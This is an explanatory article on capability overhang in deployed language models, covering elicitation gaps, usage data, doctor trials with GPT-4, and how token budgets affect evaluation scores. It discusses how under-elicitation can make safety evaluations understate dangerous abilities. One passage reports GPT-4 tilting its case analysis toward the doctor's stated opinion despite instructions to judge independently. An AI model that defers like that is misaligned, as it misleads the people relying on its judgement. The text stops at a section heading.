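# Capability overhang in deployed AI models

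## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the difference between what an AI model can do with feasible effort and what its users and evaluators have seen it do. People use the term mostly for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from huge amounts of text, and nobody specifies in advance what they will be able to do. People find out by trying things, so a company may sell a model for months before anyone learns how to get its best performance on a given task.

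The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems that each need a full proof, gives a fairly clean example. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and pick its own best one for human graders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, xAI's Grok-4 scored 21.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.1%. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got correct solutions to five of the six problems with each of the same three models, without retraining them. They put the score at about 85.7%.

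Huang and Yang added a procedure in which the model drafts a solution under instructions that put rigour ahead of the final answer, then reviews and improves the draft. A second prompt tells the model to grade the draft and write a report classifying its faults as critical errors or gaps in justification. The model revises and regrades the draft until it passes five checks out of five or clearly will not pass. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

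Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the procedure can run many times on one problem. GPT-5 also came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems, although that would have raised its baseline score too. MathArena found independent support for the result when it ran the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The procedure scored 94.5%, which ranked third against 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and ranked 92nd. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* took a similar view of Google's own Olympiad system, Deep Think, arguing that models on sale that spring already had much of the underlying ability and that Deep Think brought it out.

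### Terms

Huang and Yang used *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task through prompts, tools, compute or further training. Their loop of drafting and checking is a *scaffold* (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A *token budget* is the amount of text, counted in words and pieces of words called tokens, that a model may read and write on one task before the software stops it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning per query. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Generating 32 solutions takes roughly 32 times as much inference compute as generating one.

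An *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score on an evaluation and the best score it could get with feasible elicitation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Olympiad, the gap was at least 54 points. Evaluators sometimes report that they expect a gap. In 2024, the evaluation group METR compared AI agents with human engineers on machine-learning tasks. TIME reported that METR's researchers wrote that they had put limited effort into setting up the agents and expected much better results with better elicitation.

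The overhang has two parts. The *usage gap* is capability that someone has demonstrated but most users do not use, such as a reasoning mode that a subscriber never switches on. *Undiscovered capability* is capability that nobody has yet demonstrated. GPT-3 had some of this. Telling a language model to reason step by step before it answers often improves the answer, but Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on this technique came 19 months after the paper on GPT-3.

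The remaining terms belong to safety work. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, such as a hospital's use of a chatbot to draft letters. An *inability argument* is a safety case that rests on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing, such as break into a bank's network. *Evidence from observed use* is the record of what a deployed model has and has not done, offered as evidence of what it can or will do. An example is a year of customer conversations without a break-in. Such evidence can mislead. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found no instance of the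 type of content it was looking for in 300 ordinary outputs from three models, yet the models could reconstruct such content when it was elicited directly.

### The overhang as a formula

Let $C(m, e)$ be the score of model $m$ under elicitation method $e$. Let $F$ be the set of feasible methods and $T$ the set of methods that people have tried so far. Then

$$\text{overhang}(m) = \max_{e \in F} C(m, e) - \max_{e \in T} C(m, e).$$

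Take a test marked out of 100 and four methods, with invented numbers throughout.

| Method | What it takes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Nothing | 40 |
| Step-by-step prompt | An afternoon | 52 |
| Scaffold that checks drafts | 3,000 dollars, a good programmer, two weeks | 70 |
| Further training on similar problems | 200,000 dollars, a specialist team, three months | 85 |

Suppose people have tried only the plain question and the step-by-step prompt, so the best score so far is 52. The overhang for the same model on the same test then depends on the resources available. A student with a free weekend and no money cannot do better, so the overhang is zero. A small firm with a programmer and a month to spare can build the scaffold, which makes the overhang 70 − 52 = 18 points. A laboratory with a large budget and half a year can also do the training, which makes the overhang 85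 − 52 = 33 points.

An estimate of the overhang therefore means little unless it specifies the actor's money, skill and time. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do in absolute terms. They add that access matters as well as money, because a government may hold classified data or special equipment that no outside tester can buy. Feasibility also changes after release, because others can copy a working scaffold once the method is public, even though it may have taken weeks to invent.

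The result depends just as much on whose attempts count as "tried". If most users only type the plain question, which scores 40 points, the firm's overhang measured from that score is 30 points. Of these, 12 (52 − 40) are a usage gap, because somebody has shown that the step-by-step prompt works, and the other 18 are undiscovered capability.

Nobody can observe the formula's first term, the best feasible score. Testers know the best score among the methods they have tried. They learn more about the best feasible score only when a new method beats that record, and even then they learn only a minimum. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, uses lying as an example. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but if the model never lies, the tester still has to guess how it would behave outside those hundred situations.

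One can also dispute what should count as the model's own ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats a capability as present when a model's average score, over a whole spread of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[\text{score}(m; q, p)\right] \geq \tau.$$

Here $q$ is a question, $p$ a prompt and $\tau$ the baseline. This formula takes an average, whereas the overhang formula takes a maximum, so a model that succeeds only under one peculiar prompt would not count as having the capability. The same paper calls a capability latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering the model while it runs, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. On that view, the step from 70 to 85 in the table measures something added by training. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026)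 draws a different distinction, in which extra reasoning and search realise more of what a system already supports, while new tools or new evidence change what it supports.

Both objections have some merit, since enough training can teach a model things it did not know. For safety, the wider definition still seems better. A person who can run a model can often give it tools and sometimes train it, and any resulting harm is the same whether or not the model had the skill beforehand.

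### Why the two parts matter differently

The usage gap is mainly economic. Somebody has demonstrated the ability, so evaluators can test for it and developers can build safeguards around it. People who do not use it lose mostly time and money, and habits change. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users send large reasoning models three times as many requests as they did seven months earlier.

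Undiscovered capability is mainly a safety matter, because developers choose safeguards based on what they believe a model can do. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and develop attacks that exploit them, without human direction. The level does not depend on how a typical customer uses Astra. If the evaluators had failed to find the right tools, they could have assigned the model a lower level, with weaker safeguards. Goemans and colleagues use the term "overhang cost" for the expected harm of failing to elicit a particular capability.

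Many safety plans set a red line, a level of ability at which a developer must stop or add protection. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if models have large untapped abilities, a model may already be well past the line by the time a test shows it has reached it. Several commenters dispute the size of the problem. One, writing when GPT-5 was current, guesses that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to draw out much of the ability that is easy to reach. The commenter adds that models may still have untapped ability on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check.

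The division is not exact. A few users can do harm with an ability that most ignore, and an undiscovered ability may be a useful medical or scientific skill.

### How the phrase changed its meaning

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee, did much to spread the phrase through his newsletter, and it was in use by the end of 2022. In the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. He expected the public to discover its capabilities together over the following years, and concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either.

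In that sense, an overhang exists because people don't know what a model can do, and the developer knows no more than anyone else. Clark (2025) kept to this sense in *Import AI 438*, where he described a scaffold that brought AI systems up to the level of security professionals in a realistic test and concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited". In the same issue, an essay on something closer to the usage gap argued that most of what AI can now do stays hidden from most people because seeing it takes both curiosity and free time.

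On 18 January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) gave the phrase a different meaning, defining the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared the abilities of AI tools with "how typical users are using them". The same day, in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote of an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". His version compared two groups of people and no longer referred to the model's limits.

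The new definition also changed how the overhang is measured. OpenAI compares heavy users with typical ones and finds that heavy users draw seven times as much reasoning from the model. People have already seen models do everything the heavy users do, so none of it counts as overhang in Clark's sense. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that its measure is an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the true ceiling of the tools. The proposed remedy also changed, from exploration to wider access, training courses and national partnerships, several of which OpenAI offers. Because OpenAI sells AI, it has an obvious interest in defining the overhang as a problem that more use of AI would solve, though that doesn't make its economic argument wrong.

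The newer meaning has spread. *The Capability Overhang*, a policy commentary from April 2026, uses the phrase for a period in which models can carry out complex tasks but institutions lag behind. In a Microsoft article, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, applies it to models that can do more than people use them for. *Hardware overhang* is a different, older term for having more computing power than current algorithms can use well.

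### Four ways an ability stays hidden

1. Nobody asks. Step-by-step prompting needed no new software and no extra training, only somebody to think of it.
2. The budget is too small. Huang and Yang saw Gemini 2.5 Pro use up nearly all of its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft of a solution, which was too few for a typical Olympiad problem. Asking the model to review its draft gave it a fresh allowance.
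3. The software is wrong. In the security test that Clark described, one existing scaffold stalled at an early stage because its plan of tasks was too rigid, and it found nothing.
4. The model needs further training. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes that training as unlocking an ability of existing models to form their own chains of thought. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

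Goemans and colleagues classify the same causes by what an actor adds after the developer has finished: computation ("inference gain"), scaffolds, tools and narrow retraining ("systems gain"), or restricted data and equipment ("asset gain"). Their scheme has no separate category for questions nobody thought to ask, though a new prompt would fall under systems gain. In practice the causes overlap. The Olympiad models had too few tokens for a single attempt, no software to check their drafts, and a baseline prompt that Huang and Yang replaced with one demanding rigour. The published scores do not show how much each change contributed.

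## How much of a model's ability people use

The companies that run the models hold most of the direct evidence on the usage gap, because they can see how their customers use the models. OpenAI published some of it in January 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. To measure how deeply people used the product, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text a model produces before answering. Models usually produce more of it for harder questions.

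### Seven times the reasoning

OpenAI compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month and get the same reasoning models and tools. The sevenfold difference it found between heavy and typical users compares the subscriber at the 95th percentile with the median subscriber. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, not counting the programming tools that its engineers and researchers mostly work with.

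Both ratios rise when a person asks harder questions, but also when they just ask more of them. The heavy user used almost three times as much reasoning per message as the median user. If dividing the total ratio by the per-message ratio gives the difference in volume, the heavy user also sent about 2.4 times as many messages. OpenAI's staff used a little over five times as much reasoning per message, and the same division gives almost three times as many messages. The staff figure also compares an average with a median, and a few employees who run ChatGPT all day would raise the average a lot but hardly change the median.

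A sevenfold spread is also weak evidence that the median subscriber underuses the model. Heavy users of the telephone or the public library probably exceed the median person's use by a similar factor, and people don't take that to mean the median person uses them too little. To show a shortfall, one would need to know what the median subscriber wanted done and whether more reasoning would have improved the result.

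Reasoning tokens measure how much computation goes into an answer, not how good the answer is, so they can't show how much of a model's ability people use. A confused request can take more reasoning than a clear one that gets the same result. A newer model may also solve the same problem in fewer tokens, so the count could fall even as people get more done. The count is still a rough sign that someone asked for something that needed working out, rather than something simple like a birthday message.

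The German technology news site heise objects in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity. OpenAI's evidence for the link is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The time savings are the workers' own estimates, and people whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and save more time with it.

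The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading ones used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI points out that a 20-dollar subscription takes a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually keen. OpenAI's economic blueprint for the European Union (2026) uses the median Plus subscriber, which limits the influence of a few very heavy users but doesn't correct for differences in who subscribes.

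OpenAI's figures on tools are easier to interpret. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff, at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. All three abilities had been demonstrated and employers had paid for them, so this is a usage gap in the strict sense. At least four in five users had tried each tool, but a single attempt is enough to count, so the share who rarely or never use data analysis must be larger than 19%. Some of these people will have jobs that don't require it.

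### Weak demand

As heise points out, the January report doesn't address the fact that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. Two of OpenAI's other publications show how it would benefit. *AI for human agency* notes that seven times the thinking power also means seven times the computing power, and *The work now within reach* explains that OpenAI's prices "let customers spend more as they find more value".

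The technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes light use to the product itself. *How will OpenAI compete?* (Evans, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only 5% of users pay. In his view, talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid saying that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that people want enough to keep using. A better model won't necessarily help someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may not suit the task they have.

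Evans and OpenAI are partly talking about different people. The sevenfold ratio describes Plus subscribers, who belong to the 5%, while most of the light users in Evans's figure pay nothing. He has a good point about those non-paying users, since a person with no task for the model loses nothing by not using it. But what people want from a product depends on what they think it can do. Someone who doesn't know that ChatGPT can tidy a messy spreadsheet will say they have no use for it. Usage records don't show the difference between that person and someone who has no spreadsheets, because neither sends a message.

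Researchers can remove the effect of demand by giving everyone the same task, then compare the results people get with the model to the results the model gets alone.

### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 50 American doctors. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

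The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt refined over several rounds, and its median score was 92%. That was 16 points above the doctors without access, with a wide confidence interval from 2 to 30. So the doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored well below what it could score on its own with that prompt.

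Goh and colleagues kept transcripts for 22 of the 25 doctors in that group, and all 22 had used the model, so they did not simply ignore it. Inexperience is a more likely cause, since nine of the 25 had used a language model at most once before. Doctors who used one at least monthly gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest lost half a point, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that practice helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the other proposed explanations: weak prompts, doctors holding on to their first diagnosis, and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review notes that the trial tested none of these.

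The marking scheme may also account for some of the 16 points. Graders gave up to two points for correct evidence for or against a diagnosis and none for wrong or missing answers. A language model can fill in a form thoroughly in seconds, but a doctor with ten minutes per case may have thought of a relevant finding and not bothered to type it.

In a second trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried to recover the lost points. They recruited 70 doctors and kept the format, cases and marking scheme, but used a customised GPT-4 and changed how doctors worked with it. A member of the team first showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the model. The model offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, where the form asked for three of each. It could then compare its assessment with the doctor's, noting where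 they agreed and disagreed and criticising both. One group saw the model's analysis before writing anything, while the other answered alone, pasted in the case with their answers, and then revised their answers.

| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources only | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) |
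| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The second trial had no separate control group, so the 75% is the doctor-first group's score before they consulted the model. The rise from 75% to 82% compares the same doctors before and after consulting it, and a second look at the case might have raised their scores a little without any AI. The 75% and 85% scores come from two different groups.

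Even so, the two trials together are fairly good evidence that doctors in the first trial used GPT-4 poorly. Doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials. GPT-4 alone scored no higher in the second, so a better model can't explain why the doctors' gain from using it grew from 2 points to between 7 and 10. It is harder to tell which change in the procedure mattered, particularly because more of the doctors in the second trial used generative AI frequently (between a third and two fifths, compared with 16% in the first).

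Skilled conversation does not seem to have been essential. In the doctor-first group, 14 of the 43 doctors typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, and all 14 still changed something after reading the reply. Pasting in the full case may have accounted for much of the effect.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that users can affect the model's performance without meaning to. They had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis often leaned towards what the doctor had already written. A user who states a mistaken view first may therefore get a worse answer than one who only asks the question.

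### What people infer from one answer

The doctors had no say in what to ask. In ordinary use people decide for themselves which jobs to give a model, and they decide largely by guessing from what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study that guess. They write a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x)).$$

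Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a question, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise. $h$ is the share of all questions put to the model that are $x$. An ordinary benchmark fixes the list of questions in advance, but in use the list depends on the model, because people choose their questions after seeing how it performs.

A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic. Its user realizes this, asks only for arithmetic and gets a correct answer every time. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do well at arithmetic, concludes that it is good at mathematics and asks for all three equally often, so a third of the answers are wrong.

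To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed each participant how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using test questions on 79 subjects, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise them.

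People did not change their minds for most random pairs of questions. They were more likely to do so after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). A correct answer to an easy question about colours did little to change people's expectations on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This could easily produce a usage gap, because someone who sees a model make one silly error may stop giving it harder work that it would do well. However, the survey recorded only people's beliefs, not what they went on to do.

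People also trusted models too much. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well their answers matched what people would expect of them. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who is willing to rely on a model they think is more likely right than wrong. But it scored worst (0.379) for a cautious user who wants to be 99% sure, below even the much smaller Alpaca (0.392).

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the margin is very small. At the 99% level, the score comes almost entirely from how much people doubted the model on questions it went on to get wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and a score near 0.38 means that people gave the model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People seem to have been about equally bad at predicting the failures of every model.

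Token counts like OpenAI's can't distinguish productive use from misplaced trust, because a long chain of reasoning raises the total even when the model gets the question wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives examples of beliefs that lead people to underrate a model. People who think of it as mere autocomplete tend to discount what it can do with tools, while those who think it produces the average of the internet assume bland writing is inevitable, when a different prompt or setting would change it.

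### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's researchers are close to ideal users of its models, with expert knowledge, early access and very large budgets. If poor use fully explained the capability overhang, they should get nearly everything out of the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how they work with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

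*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median researcher in October used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In mid-August, by OpenAI's slightly different count, they ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, so even these users had recently been giving the models much less work.

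The agents still failed at more than half of the longer tasks. In October they completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI notes, researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so better models and better task choices could both have raised the rates.

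The results by type of work are more informative. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Both kinds of work came from the same research organisation, with expert users and good access to models, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the 54-point difference. Missing ability seems a better explanation for much of it. In interviews, the researchers complained about the agents' weak research judgement and "AI slop", which fits that explanation. They still value the agents, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best ones.

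These rates are compatible with what OpenAI had announced two months earlier, though they look low beside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI said it had an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The milestone describes tasks the system can do, whereas the October figures are success rates over everything researchers gave it, well defined or not.

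Anthropic also reports rapid growth in use. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself. METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

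### Do benchmarks overstate ability?

The writer Ramez Naam uses the internal figures to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones that fill a working day, because benchmark tasks need answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success. The horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

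Twelve minutes is hard to square with agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, until one looks at how slowly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's usual method assumes that the success rate $p$ depends on task length $t$ as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b \log_2 t.$$

Fitting this curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with 170 and 340 minutes as the middles of the shorter and longer ranges, gives $b \approx 0.46$, a fairly flat curve. The same agents therefore have a horizon of a little over two hours at 50% reliability but only about 16 minutes at 80%, which is close to Naam's figure.

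Some critics have told Naam that researchers may delegate impossible tasks, whereas benchmark makers normally check that their tasks have solutions. The same curve gives a rough estimate of the effect. If one delegated task in ten were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes, and if one in five were, it would be about 44 minutes. The benchmark-based horizon is roughly six and a half hours (33 times 12 minutes), so impossible tasks would have to be very common to account for the whole gap.

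So Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do reliably in this sort of work. When a result is disappointing for that reason, there is no overhang, because no feasible effort would have got the task done. But the ratio of 33 reflects both missing ability and other factors, including vague instructions, poor access to tools and whatever the researchers have yet to learn about delegating.

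### Telling poor use from missing ability

The doctors' trials suggest a way to separate poor use from missing ability. Researchers can keep the model and tasks fixed, change how people use the model, and measure how much the score rises. Any rise shows how much of the original shortfall came from poor use. OpenAI could give a sample of its failed October tasks back to the same models with clearer instructions, other tools and several attempts. Tasks that then succeeded would count as cases of poor use. Those that still failed would be harder to classify, because the model might lack the ability or people might not yet have found a way to bring it out.

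On present evidence, poor use matters most when a problem is self-contained and can be pasted whole into the model, as with the doctors' cases, while missing ability matters more in long, loosely specified work such as OpenAI's research. The medical result therefore carries over only partly to a hospital, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case before GPT-4 saw it. As Goh and colleagues point out, their trial did not test whether the model could interview a patient and collect those facts itself.

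## What larger compute budgets reveal

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, so a model may fail a task only because its budget ran out. One way to find out whether it lacked the ability is to let it keep working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given models far larger budgets than usual on hard tasks, and they solved some tasks only late in the longer runs.

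### How a token budget cuts a task short

An agent works through a task in a loop. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, reasons about what to do and issues a command, such as a request to list the files on a server. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the history, which the model rereads before it chooses the next step. This rereading counts towards the token budget. If the history is 100,000 tokens long, each step uses at least 100,000 tokens, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows about 25 steps. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through exploiting a security flaw scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the flaw.

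Long tasks suffer most from this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete it, using 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

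The fitted exponent implies that a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Those steps are much larger than the exponent implies, so the rule is probably very loose. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend. But if the trend roughly holds, a fixed budget that allows a full attempt at a short task covers only part of an attempt at a long one.

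### From repeated runs to a success curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give every run a large budget and record when it succeeds. Let $s_i$ be the best score that run $i$ reaches, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. The credit for run $i$ at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

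and the success curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all the runs.

Suppose an agent attempts one task five times, each time with a budget of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.8 million tokens in one run, 3 million in another and 9 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The measured success rate is 20% for budgets from 0.8 million tokens, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 9 million. An evaluator with a budget of 2.5 million would have reported 20%. The same five runs give an estimate for every smaller budget, although an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

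To measure whether a curve is still rising at the budget limit, or cap, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$ (about 0.3) converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / 0.3, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau.

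The curve of score against token budget can never fall, because each run keeps its best score. With more tokens under the same rules, the model would therefore score at least as high as it did at the cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the model would probably score higher, since some runs succeeded shortly before the cut-off and others would probably have succeeded shortly after it. The slope does not show how much higher. Even if the curve is flat, a different scaffold might raise the score by using the same tokens better.

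The 1-point threshold is also easy to pass. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single success in the last doubling gives a slope of more than 5 points. On TerminalBench, with 430 runs per curve, two late successes are enough to pass the threshold. One model's rising curve is therefore weak evidence, though the evidence is stronger when every model shows the same pattern.

### Results on seven benchmarks

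The main experiment covered six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times. McFadyen and colleagues added existing AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. They changed three things about the usual set-up:

- Budgets ran from 5 million to 30 million tokens in the main experiment, and up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests.
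- When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. Without this, a long run would overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.
- A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. If it kept submitting the same answer, the software ended the run.

In half of the main runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, while in the other half it learned only that the software had saved it. McFadyen and colleagues kept the methods simple so that the results would show what anyone could get without designing a scaffold for each benchmark.

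The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the new limit. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Usual budget | New budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
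| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the budget rose by less than half. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models tested on the cybersecurity suite were also still improving at the limit. That suite has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain of the large gains because it rests on 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, and it varied by about 11 points between models.

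HealthBench scores stayed flat as the compute budget grew, but the models hardly used the extra budget. Without feedback, every run ended because the model repeated itself, and none ran out of tokens. The flat curve shows that these models settle on an answer early in this set-up, but ten million tokens of real work on a medical question might still improve the answer.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. The best submission beat the first by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro came even though tokens beyond the usual limit added almost nothing there. Published evaluations that specify the number of submissions nearly always allow just one.

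### Why one software gain is 25% and another 1 point

AISI reports in its companion article that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's gains on the same benchmarks are 1.3 and 0.3 points. Both can be correct because they cover different token ranges. The article measures gains from 1 million tokens, and the paper measures them from the top of the published range. On SWE-Bench Pro, the article's range ends at 10 million tokens and the paper's begins at 16 million, by which point the models had already made most of their progress.

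The article's figure seems the better guide to what published scores miss. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median task has a limit of only 15 minutes. For SWE-Bench Pro, published limits range from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Many evaluators therefore probably stop while scores are still rising quickly with additional tokens. Readers often cannot check this, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined gave no token limit.

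### Newer models gain more from long runs

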